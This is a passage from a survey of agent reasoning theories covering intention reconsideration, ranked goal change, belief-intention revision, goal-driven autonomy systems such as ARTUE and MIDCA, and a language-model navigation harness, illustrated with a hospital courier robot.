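In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge have the agent decide, as it acts, whether to reconsider its plan. They treat reconsidering as an action whose value is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus what the agent loses by spending time thinking. The agent reconsiders if this value is higher than the value of continuing with its plan. For example, suppose a hospital courier needs half a minute to confirm an order with the ward, and wastes 20 minutes if it carries out an order that has been withdrawn. If 1 percent of orders are withdrawn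 during the trip, confirming saves 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 minutes on average, which is less than the half minute it takes, so the courier should keep going. If 10 percent are withdrawn, confirming saves two minutes on average, so the courier should confirm.

In Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld experiments, agents that chose in this way outperformed agents with fixed policies. But the agent is assumed to know already how likely its environment is to change, and that likelihood must stay fixed. Schut and Wooldridge concede that this is a demanding assumption. The courier's 1 percent would have to come from records of past orders. If the ward adopted a new system that made staff change their orders constantly, the robot would keep using the old figure.

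### Ranked goals

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues find that many systems for programming agents let an agent suspend a goal as well as keep or drop it. The agent may first hold a new goal as suspended, activate it when it has the resources, and suspend it again if something more important comes up. It then needs a way to decide which goals to pursue at any moment.

*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) uses a ranking to determine which goals an agent keeps, suspends or drops. The agent has a list of goals ranked by importance, with 0 the most important. The goals may conflict, and some may be impossible. After every event, the agent works out again which goals to pursue by narrowing down a set of futures, where a future is an infinite sequence of situations that possible actions and events could bring about.

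1. Start with all the futures the agent considers possible.
2. Take the goal with rank 0 and find the futures in the current set that satisfy it.
3. If there are any, keep only those, and mark the goal active. If there are none, leave the set as it was and mark the goal inactive.
4. Do the same for rank 1, rank 2 and so on.

Let C be the set of futures the agent has kept so far and Gₙ the set of futures that satisfy the goal with rank n. At each rank, the agent replaces C with C ∩ Gₙ unless that intersection is empty. A chosen goal, Khan and Lespérance's counterpart of an intention, is anything that is true in all the futures left at the end.

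In the example, a person wants, in order of importance, to be rich always, to get a PhD eventually, and to be happy always. Getting the PhD is incompatible with each of the other two goals, which are compatible with each other. Four possible futures are enough to run the procedure.

| Future | Always rich | Gets a PhD | Always happy | Still possible after bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
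| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The person applies the procedure once at the start and again after going bankrupt.

| Step | Futures left at the start | Futures left after bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering any goal | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Rank 0: be rich | 1, 2 | 3, 4 (goal inactive) |
| Rank 1: get a PhD | 1, 2 (goal inactive) | 3 |
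| Rank 2: be happy | 1 | 3 (goal inactive) |

At first the person pursues wealth and happiness. After the bankruptcy, the person gives up both and pursues the PhD, even though happiness is still possible in future 4. "Be happy" was active only because "be rich" had excluded the PhD. Once the person drops "be rich", it no longer excludes the PhD, which ranks above happiness.

This could not happen to a persistent goal. Cohen and Levesque's conditions would require the person to keep pursuing happiness and forgo the PhD, because the person is not yet happy for good, could still be, and has lost no reason for wanting to be. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their chosen goals are less persistent than Bratman's intentions. They model an idealized agent that always pursues the best combination of goals its ranking allows, and by that standard the switch is right. In practice, an agent that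 reconsiders everything after each event resembles the least committed agent in Pollack's experiments. Khan and Lespérance call this constant reconsideration a limitation and suggest a future version that reconsiders only under specific conditions.

The ranking is also a crude measure of importance. Because the agent settles each rank before considering the next, one goal outweighs any number of goals below it. If the courier's sample ranks first, the robot will abandon ten other deliveries for it, even if arriving slightly later would not harm the sample.

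The method has the advantage of keeping inactive goals on the list. Suppose the courier also has an order to collect linen by noon, ranked below the sample, but has no time for both, so the linen goal is inactive. When the ward withdraws the sample order, the courier removes that goal from the list and repeats the procedure, and the linen goal becomes active without a new order. If the ward then orders antibiotics at rank 0, the courier adds that goal at the top and moves the others down a rank.

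When an agent drops a goal, it should also drop anything it planned only to achieve that goal. Khan and Lespérance suggest storing each subgoal together with its parent, for example as "be on the lab floor and have the sample in Lab 2". Dropping a goal then removes every stored goal that implies it. If the robot drops the goal of having the sample in Lab 2, this combined entry is removed too, so the robot isn't left with the subgoal of being on the lab floor.

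### Requests and cancellations

In change D, someone cancels a request, which is the main subject of Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque's *Goal Change* (2005). Their agent adopts any goal another agent requests, unless that goal conflicts with one it already has, and keeps it until the requester cancels the request. To schedule a meeting, for example, an organizer program asks each participant's software agent to adopt the goal of getting its owner to the meeting. If anyone declines, the organizer cancels all its requests so that the others can free up their calendars.

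To process a cancellation, the agent returns to the goals it had just before the original request and then reapplies the later requests that it accepted. This is simpler than contracting a belief set because the history of requests determines which goals to drop, so the agent needs no entrenchment ordering. A truth maintenance system works similarly, removing a belief when it loses its only justification. Shapiro and colleagues note that their definitions don't work properly with duplicate requests, such as when the ward orders the same delivery twice and cancels once.

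The agent also keeps a goal that it knows to be impossible. Suppose the lift is broken and the courier robot has no other route. Then no future that it considers possible satisfies its goals. A sentence counts as a goal if it holds in every such future, and since there are none, every sentence becomes a goal, including "the sample is in the bin". The robot's goals are then as useless as an inconsistent belief set until the ward cancels the request.

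| Event | Shapiro and colleagues | Khan and Lespérance |
|---|---|---|
| A new order conflicts with the current one | The robot refuses it | The order with the higher rank is active and the other waits |
| The ward cancels the current order | The robot undoes that request | The robot drops the goal, and waiting goals may become active |
| The current order becomes impossible | The robot keeps it, and its goals become inconsistent | The goal becomes inactive |

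Suppose the ward orders the antibiotics first and then cancels the sample. In the 2005 theory, the robot refuses the antibiotics order because it conflicts with the sample delivery. The cancellation later removes the delivery goal, but the robot reapplies only the requests it accepted at the time, so it ends up with neither goal. The ward would have to order the antibiotics again. With ranked goals, the robot ends up doing the same thing whichever message comes first.

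Khan and Lespérance report an intermediate theory by Shapiro and Gerhard Brewka, in which the agent drops goals that it believes are impossible or achieved. The theory allows goals to tie in rank. When two tied goals conflict, nothing determines which one the agent chooses, and its choice may change after an unrelated event. Khan and Lespérance avoid this by allowing only one goal at each rank, so someone has to break every tie in advance.

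### Do the postulates for belief carry over?

Shapiro and colleagues asked whether changing goals differs in any essential way from changing beliefs. Five years later, Khan and Lespérance could find only one published set of postulates for goal change, by da Costa Pereira and colleagues. In that work, an agent has a set of desires ordered by preference. A selection function picks the desires the agent will pursue, which are called its intentions. The postulates describe what happens when the agent acquires a new desire.

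| Postulate | Condition | Closest postulate for belief |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | The intentions are consistent and achievable | Consistency |
| I2 | No other achievable set of desires is preferable | None |
| I3 | If d is consistent with the current intentions, the agent intends d | Vacuity |
| I4 | If d conflicts with an intention that is at least as preferred, nothing changes | Contradicts Success |
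| I5 | If d is at least as preferred as every intention it conflicts with, the agent intends d and gives those up | Success, with a condition |

Consistency carries over to goals almost unchanged. Khan and Lespérance count goals as consistent if at least one possible future satisfies them all. Avoiding logical contradiction isn't enough, because "the sample is in Lab 2" and "the antibiotics are on the ward" don't contradict each other even when the robot has time for only one. Khan and Lespérance criticize da Costa Pereira and colleagues for relying on ordinary propositional logic, without a proper theory of actions and their effects.

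AGM's Success postulate, which requires the agent to accept any new sentence, does not carry over to goals. Under I4 and I5, the agent adopts a new goal only if it ranks high enough. The difference reflects what beliefs and goals are for. If the courier robot believes that the lift works and sees that it does not, the robot has a reason to change the belief, however useful it was, because it is false. If the robot wants the sample in Lab 2 and sees that it is still in its tray, the mismatch is a reason to act. An observation can show that the robot has achieved a goal, that it can't achieve it, or that the reason for the goal has lapsed, but it can't show that the goal is false. When two goals conflict, the agent therefore can't settle the matter by looking more closely and needs something else, such as a ranking, to choose between them.

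As Khan and Lespérance state them, I4 and I5 contradict each other when d and the only intention it conflicts with are equally preferred, because I4 requires the agent to keep the old intention and I5 requires it to switch. Khan and Lespérance find I2 problematic if the agent can't compare all its desires, since there may then be several sets of goals with none better than the rest. Neither problem arises with their own ranking, which has no ties or gaps. They prove versions of I1 and I3, and part of I5, for their theory and expect the rest to hold.

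Goals also differ from belief sets in what follows from them. If an agent had to intend everything that follows from its intentions and beliefs, a person who intended to have a tooth filled and believed that fillings always hurt would have to intend the pain. This is known as the side-effect problem. Rao and Georgeff avoid it by allowing an agent to have a goal without also adopting as goals all the things it believes will accompany it. Khan and Lespérance distinguish goals that an agent has for their own sake from those that only follow from several others. The courier may know that riding the lift will make a visitor wait, but it should not count the trip as a failure if nobody has to wait.

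### Revising beliefs and intentions together

Khan and Lespérance's agent has knowledge, which is always true, so it never needs to correct a mistake. But a real courier might suspend a delivery because it wrongly believes the lift is broken. Van Zee and colleagues build on the AGM theory of belief revision to study agents that revise both beliefs and intentions.

In their theory, an intention is an action paired with a time, such as (ride lift, 1). The agent's strong beliefs cover what is true and what it could do, regardless of its plans. Its weak beliefs are everything that follows from its strong beliefs and the assumption that it will carry out its intentions. A courier that intends to ride the lift at time 1 weakly believes that it will be on the lab floor at time 2, and can plan from there.

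The theory treats the effects of an intended action differently from its preconditions. The agent has to believe that the effects will occur, but as for the preconditions, it only has to avoid believing that they will fail. This lets the courier plan to hand over the sample before it knows how it will get through the door. The beliefs and intentions are coherent if the agent doesn't rule out a future in which it could carry out all its intended actions. For intentions at times 1 and 3, this requires some action x at time 2 such that

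pre(first action, x, second action)

could hold, meaning that the whole sequence is possible. Checking each action separately would not be enough. Bobby can afford food and can afford cleaning equipment, but can't afford both.

When the agent receives a new belief and a new intention together, it first revises its strong beliefs, ignoring its intentions. This prevents wishful thinking, since the robot can't conclude that the lift works just because its plan needs one. The agent then revises its intentions according to five postulates.

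| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The result is coherent |
| P2 | If the new intention is coherent on its own, the agent adopts it, even if it has to give up all the others |
| P3 | If the new intention fits with all the existing ones, the agent keeps them all |
| P4 | The agent adds no intention except the new one |
| P5 | The agent gives up no more intentions than it has to |

P2 is the counterpart of Success and the opposite of I4. Van Zee and colleagues defend it as AGM's defenders defend Success, by assuming that a separate planner has already decided to accept the new intention. Rescheduling is also left to the planner, because P4 prevents the agent from moving an old action to a new time, which would add a second new intention. Without the planner, the theory would have the same fault as the third Bobby, which could not reschedule its shopping.

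P5 can require an agent to keep parts of a plan it has abandoned. Suppose the courier intends to ride the lift, swipe its badge and hand over the sample, then learns that nobody is in Lab 2 to receive it. The courier has to give up the handover, but it could still ride the lift and swipe its badge, so P5 requires it to keep those two intentions even though they no longer serve any purpose. This happens because the intentions are a list of separate actions, with no record of which action serves which goal.

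An agent that revises its beliefs and intentions together can keep an intention that it would drop if it revised them one after the other. In van Zee and colleagues' example, a person intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. The person learns that eating after the dentist is impossible and, at the same time, decides to see a movie instead of going to eat. If the person considers both changes together, they keep the dentist and add the movie. If they first consider only the news about eating, they have to give up one of the two plans and may give up the dentist. The movie then replaces the meal, leaving only the movie. A courier that processes its messages one at a time could similarly drop a delivery it could still have made.

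The most troubling consequence arises when the plan has gaps. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and then also decides to buy cleaning equipment at time 2, but has enough money for only one. Bobby has planned nothing for time 1, when it could rob a bank. If a robbery is the only way to pay for both purchases, the two intentions are coherent, and P3 requires Bobby to keep both. Bobby's weak beliefs then imply that it will rob the bank, although nobody asked it to and it never formed that intention. The courier's equivalent might be setting off the fire alarm, if that is the only way to release the lab door in time.

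Van Zee and colleagues' solution is to add a strong belief that Bobby will never rob a bank, which makes the two purchases incoherent together. They write that Bobby will therefore not adopt the new intention, but this conflicts with P2. Bobby can afford the equipment if it doesn't buy food, so the new intention is coherent on its own, and P2 requires Bobby to adopt it and give up buying food.

Either way, Bobby no longer expects to rob a bank, but the solution represents a prohibition as a belief about what will happen, which later evidence can overturn. Van Zee and colleagues recognize this and recommend that the designer remove an action from the available actions if the agent should never perform it. That is sensible for bank robbery but not for the fire alarm, which the courier may need in a fire. Both solutions also require the designer to anticipate the unwanted action.

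To handle repeated revision, the theory adds Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates for beliefs, but it adds nothing similar for intentions. The agent keeps no list of intentions it has given up, so if the movie sells out, it will not return to its intention to go and eat. The theory's revision operator also takes only new beliefs and new intentions as input, so the ward can place an order but can withdraw it only by making the robot believe that the delivery is impossible.

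### Goals and rankings that someone has to supply

These theories start from goals that the agent already has or that somebody gives it. In Khan and Lespérance's theory, the designer specifies the initial list, and every new goal comes with a rank. Shapiro and colleagues' agent waits for requests. Van Zee and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies their postulates exactly when it has a plausibility ordering for beliefs and a selection function for intentions, but the designer has to provide both, as in AGM. If the ward's new order comes without a rank, none of these theories provides a way to decide whether antibiotics matter more than linen.

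Da Costa Pereira and colleagues come closest to an agent that produces its own goals. Their agent uses rules to derive desires from its beliefs and other desires. When its beliefs change, it drops desires that the rules no longer support and adds those that they now support. This makes the agent more responsive, but somebody still has to write the rules.

The courier needs such a rule in change D. When the ward withdraws its order, the robot already has a patient's blood in its tray. As the better theories recommend, it drops the goal of taking the blood to Lab 2 and sets off for the pharmacy. It has no instruction to return the blood to the ward or keep it cold, since the withdrawn order covered both. Unless the designer foresaw a cancellation halfway through a trip, the robot has no goal concerning the sample and will carry it around until someone notices.

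## Forming new goals when expectations fail

A human porter left with the blood from the withdrawn order would probably look for a refrigerator when the blood started to get warm, without being told. Goal formulation means creating a goal that nobody gave the agent. Since about 2010, several research groups have developed a method for this called goal-driven autonomy. The agent predicts what it will observe as it carries out its plan and considers a new goal when a prediction fails.

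### Four steps

*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes the method as four tasks for a controller that sits between a planner and the world. Along with each plan, the planner gives the controller a list of conditions that should hold after each action.

| Step | Input | Output | Usual implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a discrepancy | The expected conditions and the observed state | Any differences between them | Comparing two sets of facts |
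| Explain it | The discrepancy and the current state | A hypothesis about the cause | A truth maintenance system or a library of stored explanations |
| Formulate a goal | The discrepancy, the explanation and the current state | A new goal | Rules written by experts |
| Manage the goals | The new goal and the goals already pending | An updated list, and the goal to pursue next | Priorities fixed in advance |

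Suppose the courier has a fluent "sample cold" and a thermometer in its tray. None of its actions warms the sample, so it expects "sample cold" to stay true. After it collects the antibiotics, the thermometer shows that the sample is warm. The courier explains this by inferring that the cool pack has run out. A rule links this explanation to the goal "sample in refrigerator", and the rule's priority puts that goal ahead of delivering the antibiotics. The planner then finds a route to the nearest refrigerator.

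A different explanation would have led to a different goal. If the thermometer has failed, the sample may be fine and the robot should report a fault. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle that doesn't move when it should. If it is stuck in mud, it can back out, but this won't help if it has broken down.

The courier itself formed the goal of finding a refrigerator, but it relied on a fluent, a possible cause, a rule and a priority that its designer had supplied. Most later work on goal-driven autonomy tries to reduce how much the designer must supply in advance.

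### What should the agent expect?

The simplest check is whether the last action worked, but that misses a lot. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare several kinds of expectation, which differ in how much of the world the agent monitors. Suppose the courier plans to swipe its badge at the pharmacy door, collect the antibiotics, drive to the lift, ride to the ward and hand them over. It has just reached the lift.

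Immediate expectations cover the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next. The robot checks that it is at the lift and that the lift works.

State expectations cover the whole predicted state. The agent starts from the initial state and applies the transition function once for each action it has taken:

sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

Informed expectations cover only what the plan has achieved so far. The calculation is the same, but it starts from an empty set, E₀ = ∅:

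Eᵢ = (Eᵢ₋₁ − Del(aᵢ)) ∪ Add(aᵢ)

At the lift, this gives {pharmacy door open, carrying antibiotics, at lift}.

Regression expectations cover what the rest of the plan still needs. The agent starts from the goal, Rₙ = G, and works backwards:

Rᵢ₋₁ = (Rᵢ − Add(aᵢ)) ∪ Pre(aᵢ)

The courier's goal is {antibiotics on ward}. Before the handover, it needs {on ward, carrying antibiotics}. Riding the lift will put it on the ward, so before the ride it needs {carrying antibiotics, at lift, lift works}. The rest of the plan can succeed if and only if these three facts hold.

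The table shows which checks would reveal four different mishaps while the robot is at the lift.

| What has happened | Immediate | State | Informed | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The antibiotics fell out in the corridor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lift has broken down | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The pharmacy door has shut again | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The sample has become warm | No | Yes | No | No |

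An agent that checks only immediate expectations would ride up to the ward before discovering that it had lost the antibiotics. In the experiments that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues review, agents that checked state expectations consistently achieved their goals more often than agents that checked immediate ones. But checking state expectations also raises false alarms about things that don't affect the rest of the plan, such as the pharmacy door being shut after the agent has left or a patch of mud away from its route. Each check may also take time or energy. Agents with informed expectations still achieved all their goals and used fewer resources for sensing. Regression expectations are at least as selective about what matters for the rest of the plan, but the agent needs a complete plan and an explicit goal to calculate them.

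The last row is a problem for informed and regression expectations. They save effort by ignoring whatever the current plan doesn't use, so they would ignore the blood, which has nothing to do with fetching antibiotics. An agent that forms new goals needs to notice some things that are irrelevant to its old ones, so the checks that take the least effort can miss the reasons for a new goal.

For quantities, an agent using state expectations can predict a range. If a robot's battery holds between 60 and 64 percent and the trip uses 5 percent, the robot should arrive with between 55 and 59 percent, and anything outside that range is a discrepancy. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues know of no equivalent for informed expectations, which leave out the initial state and so have no starting value to subtract from. All four kinds of expectation are limited to the agent's fluents.

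### ARTUE, a naval agent

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented the four-step framework and an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). ARTUE commands ships in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator the US Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare. ARTUE generates explanations with de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system. Its goals come from "principles", expert-written rules that describe when to form a goal and how important that goal is.

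McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, describe the three test scenarios.

- In Scouting, ARTUE starts out identifying nearby ships. An unexpected submarine attack then gives it the goal of finding and destroying the submarine.
- In Iceberg, it is transporting cargo when a severe storm arises. It now has to seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship.
- In SubHunt, it has to destroy a submarine and also sweep the mines that the submarine lays.

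Molineaux and colleagues found that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components contributed. *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) summarizes later tests by the same researchers, in which an agent with a goal reasoner outperformed both an agent that planned only once and one that kept replanning for its original goal.

These comparisons show that the extra goals were useful, but not that ARTUE was good at choosing goals. In Iceberg, an agent that only replans its cargo delivery will not form a goal to rescue anyone, however good its planner is. ARTUE does because an expert had written a principle for it. McKenney and Ruml add that removing a part from a working system is weak evidence that the part is necessary. For example, an engine stops without its carburetor, but fuel injection might work better.

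### Costs instead of goals

Their alternative is to give the agent costs for bad events and let an ordinary planner minimize the total. They use hindsight optimization, in which the agent samples N worlds that fit its beliefs and finds the cheapest plan in each. The estimated cost of an action a is

Q(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [c(sᵢ, a) + V(γ(sᵢ, a))]

where sᵢ is the state in the i-th sampled world and V is the cost of the cheapest plan from the resulting state, up to a fixed horizon. The agent takes the action with the lowest Q, observes what happens and repeats the calculation.

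Suppose a robot courier receives a penalty of 1 for each minute it takes and 50 for a spoiled sample, and a detour to the refrigerator takes three minutes. If the cool pack runs out in four of ten sampled worlds, driving on adds an average penalty of 0.4 × 50 = 20, whereas the detour adds 3. The courier therefore goes to the refrigerator while the sample is still cold. An agent using goal-driven autonomy would wait for a discrepancy, which in this case would appear only once the sample had started to warm up.

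Paredes and Ruml observed this kind of foresight in a grid world where a harvester collects food and an invisible enemy may attack it. Their planner sent a defender with the harvester before the enemy appeared. McKenney and Ruml then tested a navy ship protecting four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. In 200 random worlds, a ship using the hindsight planner performed better on average than ships that followed a fixed patrol route or changed course after an attack. Only a planner that could see every submarine did better. The hindsight planner also made the ship patrol, although it had no goal or rule about patrolling.

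McKenney and Ruml show that a planner can produce some of ARTUE's behavior without a separate goal reasoner. They did not run ARTUE in these worlds, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better. The designer still has to anticipate problems, but now does so when setting costs and modeling what submarines might do. This seems to leave less to specify than writing rules, because one cost for a spoiled sample covers every way of spoiling it that the model can represent. But a designer who never thought about samples left over from canceled orders might leave out that cost, just as ARTUE's experts might leave out a principle.

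### Changing a goal that has become unachievable

Sometimes the agent should replace a goal with a less demanding one, which is goal change. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, use a function that covers both this and goal formulation:

β: S × G → G

Given the current state s and goal g, the agent's next goal is g′ = β(s, g). The agent builds β from transformations, each of which has preconditions and a result, like an action. The identity transformation leaves the goal unchanged. Insertion creates a goal without needing an earlier one. Generalization replaces a predicate in the goal with a broader one, so its precondition is that a broader predicate exists.

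MIDCA, a software architecture for agents, implements these transformations. It has one cycle that perceives, plans and acts, and a second that monitors the first. Its developers tested it on a task in which the agent stacks blocks into towers and can cement them together with mortar. In one example, the goal is a tower with three cemented joints, each expressed with the predicate "stably on", but the agent has only one piece of mortar.

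1. The planner looks for a way to make all three joints and returns no plan.
2. The monitoring cycle expected a plan, so the missing plan is a discrepancy. This discrepancy concerns the agent's own reasoning, not the blocks.
3. The monitoring cycle adopts a goal of its own, which is that the first cycle should have an achievable goal.
4. It looks up "stably on" in a hierarchy of predicates, finds the broader predicate "on", and rewrites the goal.
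5. The planner finds a plan for stacking the blocks without mortar.

A designer can also put the fallback inside the planner by adding a check for mortar to its instructions for building towers. This avoids the failed planning attempt, but the designer has to encode the knowledge separately in those instructions.

MIDCA's developers ran the agent 260 times on a tower-building task, with different amounts of mortar and numbers of goals. Each block in a tower earned one point and each mortared joint earned another, so a tower of four blocks was worth seven points with mortar and four without. With plenty of mortar, agents that could change their goals did no better than agents with fixed goals. As mortar became scarce, the scores of the fixed-goal agents fell to zero, while the others kept earning points.

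The fixed-goal agent's zero follows almost directly from the setup. When it can't cement every joint, it has no plan, so it doesn't stack even the blocks it could. The experiment shows that a fallback goal is valuable in such cases, but experts had chosen the fallback. They wrote the transformations, the hierarchy that places "on" above "stably on", and the expectation that planning should produce a plan.

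A hierarchy also doesn't show which part of a goal matters. If Lab 2 is closed, the courier could generalize "sample in Lab 2" to "sample in a lab" and deliver the blood to a lab that can't run the test. MIDCA's developers warn against changing goals too freely, because an agent that drops all its goals can succeed by doing nothing. They leave open how an agent should decide between changing its plan and changing its goal.

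### Learning the experts' part

Powell and colleagues replaced ARTUE's principles with knowledge learned from an expert. Their agent, T-ARTUE, stores cases. Each one records a state, a discrepancy and its explanation, along with the goal that the agent chose and how important that goal was. When a new discrepancy arises, the agent looks for the most similar case. Similarity is roughly the weighted share of the stored facts that are also true now:

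similarity = (total weight of matching facts) / (total weight of all facts in the case)

The agent also considers how important the stored goal is. The less similar the best-matching case is, the more likely the agent is to ask the expert for help.

At first the agent gives all facts equal weight, although most of the 40 to 70 facts in a case are irrelevant, such as the position of a distant helicopter. When a second storm approaches, the ships are in different places, so the agent doesn't recognize the situation and asks the expert again. Once it has several cases with the goal of seeking shelter, it looks for facts they share and asks the expert to confirm a rule, for example that signs of a storm call for shelter. It then gives those facts more weight. The expert can also criticize the agent's choices after each trial.

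Powell and colleagues tested T-ARTUE with programs that answered its questions in place of human experts. It maintained 90 percent of ARTUE's performance after five trials in the submarine scenario and after 15 in Iceberg. It asked an average of 26.9 questions over a 30-trial training run in the submarine scenario and 11.2 in Iceberg. When it received no criticism after the trials, it sometimes failed catastrophically because its questions could not correct a wrong assumption it had made early on. With this method, nobody has to write every rule in advance, but someone must still know the right goal when the agent asks. The agent also needs a list of the types of goal its planner accepts.

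Other projects draw on different sources of knowledge. In 2011, Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, presented LGDA, which combines stored cases with reinforcement learning to learn what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. In a complex video game, LGDA significantly outperformed versions of itself with parts removed. The reward is easy to define in a game with a score, but a hospital would have to assign a numerical value to outcomes such as an unspoiled blood sample. *Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy* reduces the engineering work by having agents learn from demonstrations, but this requires someone who can already do the task.

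M-ARTUE, another extension of ARTUE, replaces the principles for choosing goals with three general motivators. The social motivator favors goals that people have given the agent, the opportunity motivator favors saving resources and keeping options open, and the exploration motivator favors visiting new states. The agent scores a goal g by

score(g) = Σₘ uₘ(s) × fₘ(g)

where uₘ(s) is the urgency of motivator m in the current state and fₘ(g) is how well the plan for g would serve it.

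Suppose delivering the antibiotics has a fitness of 1 for the social motivator and 0.2 for the opportunity motivator, while recharging has a fitness of 0 and 1 respectively. Suppose also that social urgency is 0.6 and exploration is left out. With a full battery, the urgency of opportunity might be 0.2, so delivery scores 0.64 and recharging scores 0.2. With a low battery, it might be 0.9, so delivery scores 0.78 and recharging scores 0.9. The robot then recharges first, without anyone having to write a rule about batteries.

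In a Mars rover simulation, M-ARTUE performed about as well as ARTUE. General motivators can help an agent respond to situations that no rule covers, but they only lead it to pursue what its designer thought an agent should generally seek. None of these three would lead the robot to cool the blood, since nobody has asked for it and it saves the robot no resources.

### Events that nobody listed

Most of these agents must explain a surprise before they choose a goal, and like Boutilier's method for belief change, they can only explain it by causes they already know about. Two of ARTUE's developers later studied how agents could learn models of unknown events. Such a model resembles an action rule, except that the agent doesn't choose when the event happens.

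Suppose the courier robot's samples become warm on three trips even though the cool packs are fresh. The robot could posit an unknown event that makes "sample cold" false, then look for something that only these trips had in common. If it had passed the boiler room on all three trips and on no others, it could make passing the boiler room a precondition of the event. It could then prevent the problem by choosing another corridor, instead of only reacting to it.

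To learn this way, the robot must encounter the surprise more than once and have a fluent for being near the boiler room, or for something that reliably accompanies it. If the real cause is a batch of faulty cool packs and the robot has no term for batches, it may wrongly attribute the surprises to a corridor where they happened to occur.

### Which discrepancies are problems?

An agent that reacts to every surprise will rarely finish anything. In an example from Kondrakunta and colleagues, a roommate starts playing loud music. This is a problem for someone studying for an exam but not for someone doing laundry. They propose that a discrepancy d is a problem if it meets four conditions:

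- d is true in the observed state but not in the expected state.
- d restricts one of the agent's existing goals, meaning that no plan can achieve that goal while d remains true.
- The agent has an explanation that traces d to a root cause.
- The agent did not have that root cause as a goal.

One example is an underwater robot that clears mines from two areas of a shipping lane. On its way to them, it detects an unexpected mine outside the lane. Ships won't pass that way, so the robot continues with its plan. Later it finds a mine inside the lane, between the two areas, and adopts the goal of removing it.

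The robot's initial goals are to clear the first area, clear the second and return home. None of them covers the safety of ships, and the robot might well achieve all three with the new mine still in place. In practice, a hand-built explanation pattern distinguishes the two mines because it applies only inside the lane. The pattern chosen also determines the new goal. In another example from Kondrakunta and colleagues, the pattern traces a mine to an enemy vessel, and the robot adopts the goal of apprehending that vessel. They assume that the robot always finds exactly one explanation for a problem.

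The formal conditions would serve the courier badly, because they wouldn't count the warm sample as a problem. The robot's only remaining goal is to deliver the antibiotics, and it can do that with a warm sample in its tray. The second condition prevents pointless reactions by counting a surprise as a problem only if it restricts a goal the robot already has, so it can't reveal that a goal is missing. Kondrakunta and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty, noting that there is no accepted definition of a correct set of goals outside particular applications.

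### Corrective goals in ordinary language

A language model can suggest goals that nobody entered in a library. *NavHarness* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to guide a robot through unfamiliar places according to instructions such as "pass the chair, then turn left". General-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fill four roles without special training in navigation.

1. The Goal Agent reads the instruction, the current camera image and a record of the trip. It writes one local goal and a question for checking whether the robot has achieved it.
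2. The Visuomotor Agent chooses movements toward that goal.
3. After each short sequence of movements, the Verify Agent answers the question from what the camera shows. If the question asks whether both a green sofa and a doorway are in view, seeing only the sofa is not enough.
4. When the robot has achieved a goal, the Memory Agent can condense the record of that stage into a summary.

If the scene no longer fits the goal, the Goal Agent writes a corrective one. For example, when the robot unexpectedly reaches a stairway, the new goal is to return to the corridor and then resume the route. This resembles the loop in goal-driven autonomy, with the question serving as the expectation. But here the model writes both the question and the goal for the situation at hand, so no expert has to write a rule about stairways in advance.

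Shi and colleagues compared NavHarness with Codex CLI, OpenAI's general-purpose agent program, using the same models and 100 simulated routes from each of two benchmarks, R2R-CE and RxR-CE. RxR-CE generally has longer routes and more detailed instructions. The table shows the percentage of routes completed successfully, with memory compression switched off.

| Benchmark | Model | Codex CLI | NavHarness |
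|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| R2R-CE | GPT-6 Astra | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| RxR-CE | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| RxR-CE | GPT-6 Astra | 76.3 | 82.5 |

With GPT-6 Astra, NavHarness also beat the best listed system trained specifically for navigation, which completed 72.1 percent of routes on R2R-CE and 76.5 percent on RxR-CE. On a real four-legged robot, it succeeded in 83.3 percent of 24 trials, compared with 50 percent for the best of four trained navigation systems.

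The gains over Codex CLI are only four to six points, or about five routes in a hundred, so chance could explain any one of them. But they are all in the same direction, and a weaker model, Qwen-3.6-plus, also improved, from 28 to 32 percent on R2R-CE. Changing the model made a much larger difference on the longer routes, where replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra raised Codex CLI's score from 28.0 to 76.3 percent. Shi and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't separate the effects of writing goals and verifying them. The real-world test did not include Codex CLI, so we can't tell how much of the success there came from the model alone.

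NavHarness still depends on what the robot can observe. The real robot had one forward-facing camera, and obstacles outside its view sometimes led to unsafe movements. The original instruction also stays in force and constrains every corrective goal, which keeps a detour from becoming a new mission. A courier built the same way could write the goal "find a refrigerator" without a prepared rule, but it would have to justify that goal by an instruction that now mentions only antibiotics.

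## Changing the terms in which a problem is stated

In change E, samples must stay under chain of custody, which the courier robot has no terms to describe. It needs a reformulation, a change in the vocabulary or structure it uses to state its problem. Researchers use "reformulation" for three activities. An agent can restate a problem it already describes correctly to make it easier to solve. It can repair a vocabulary in which one word covers things it should distinguish. Or it can begin to consider a possibility it previously could not represent.

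### A better description of the same problem

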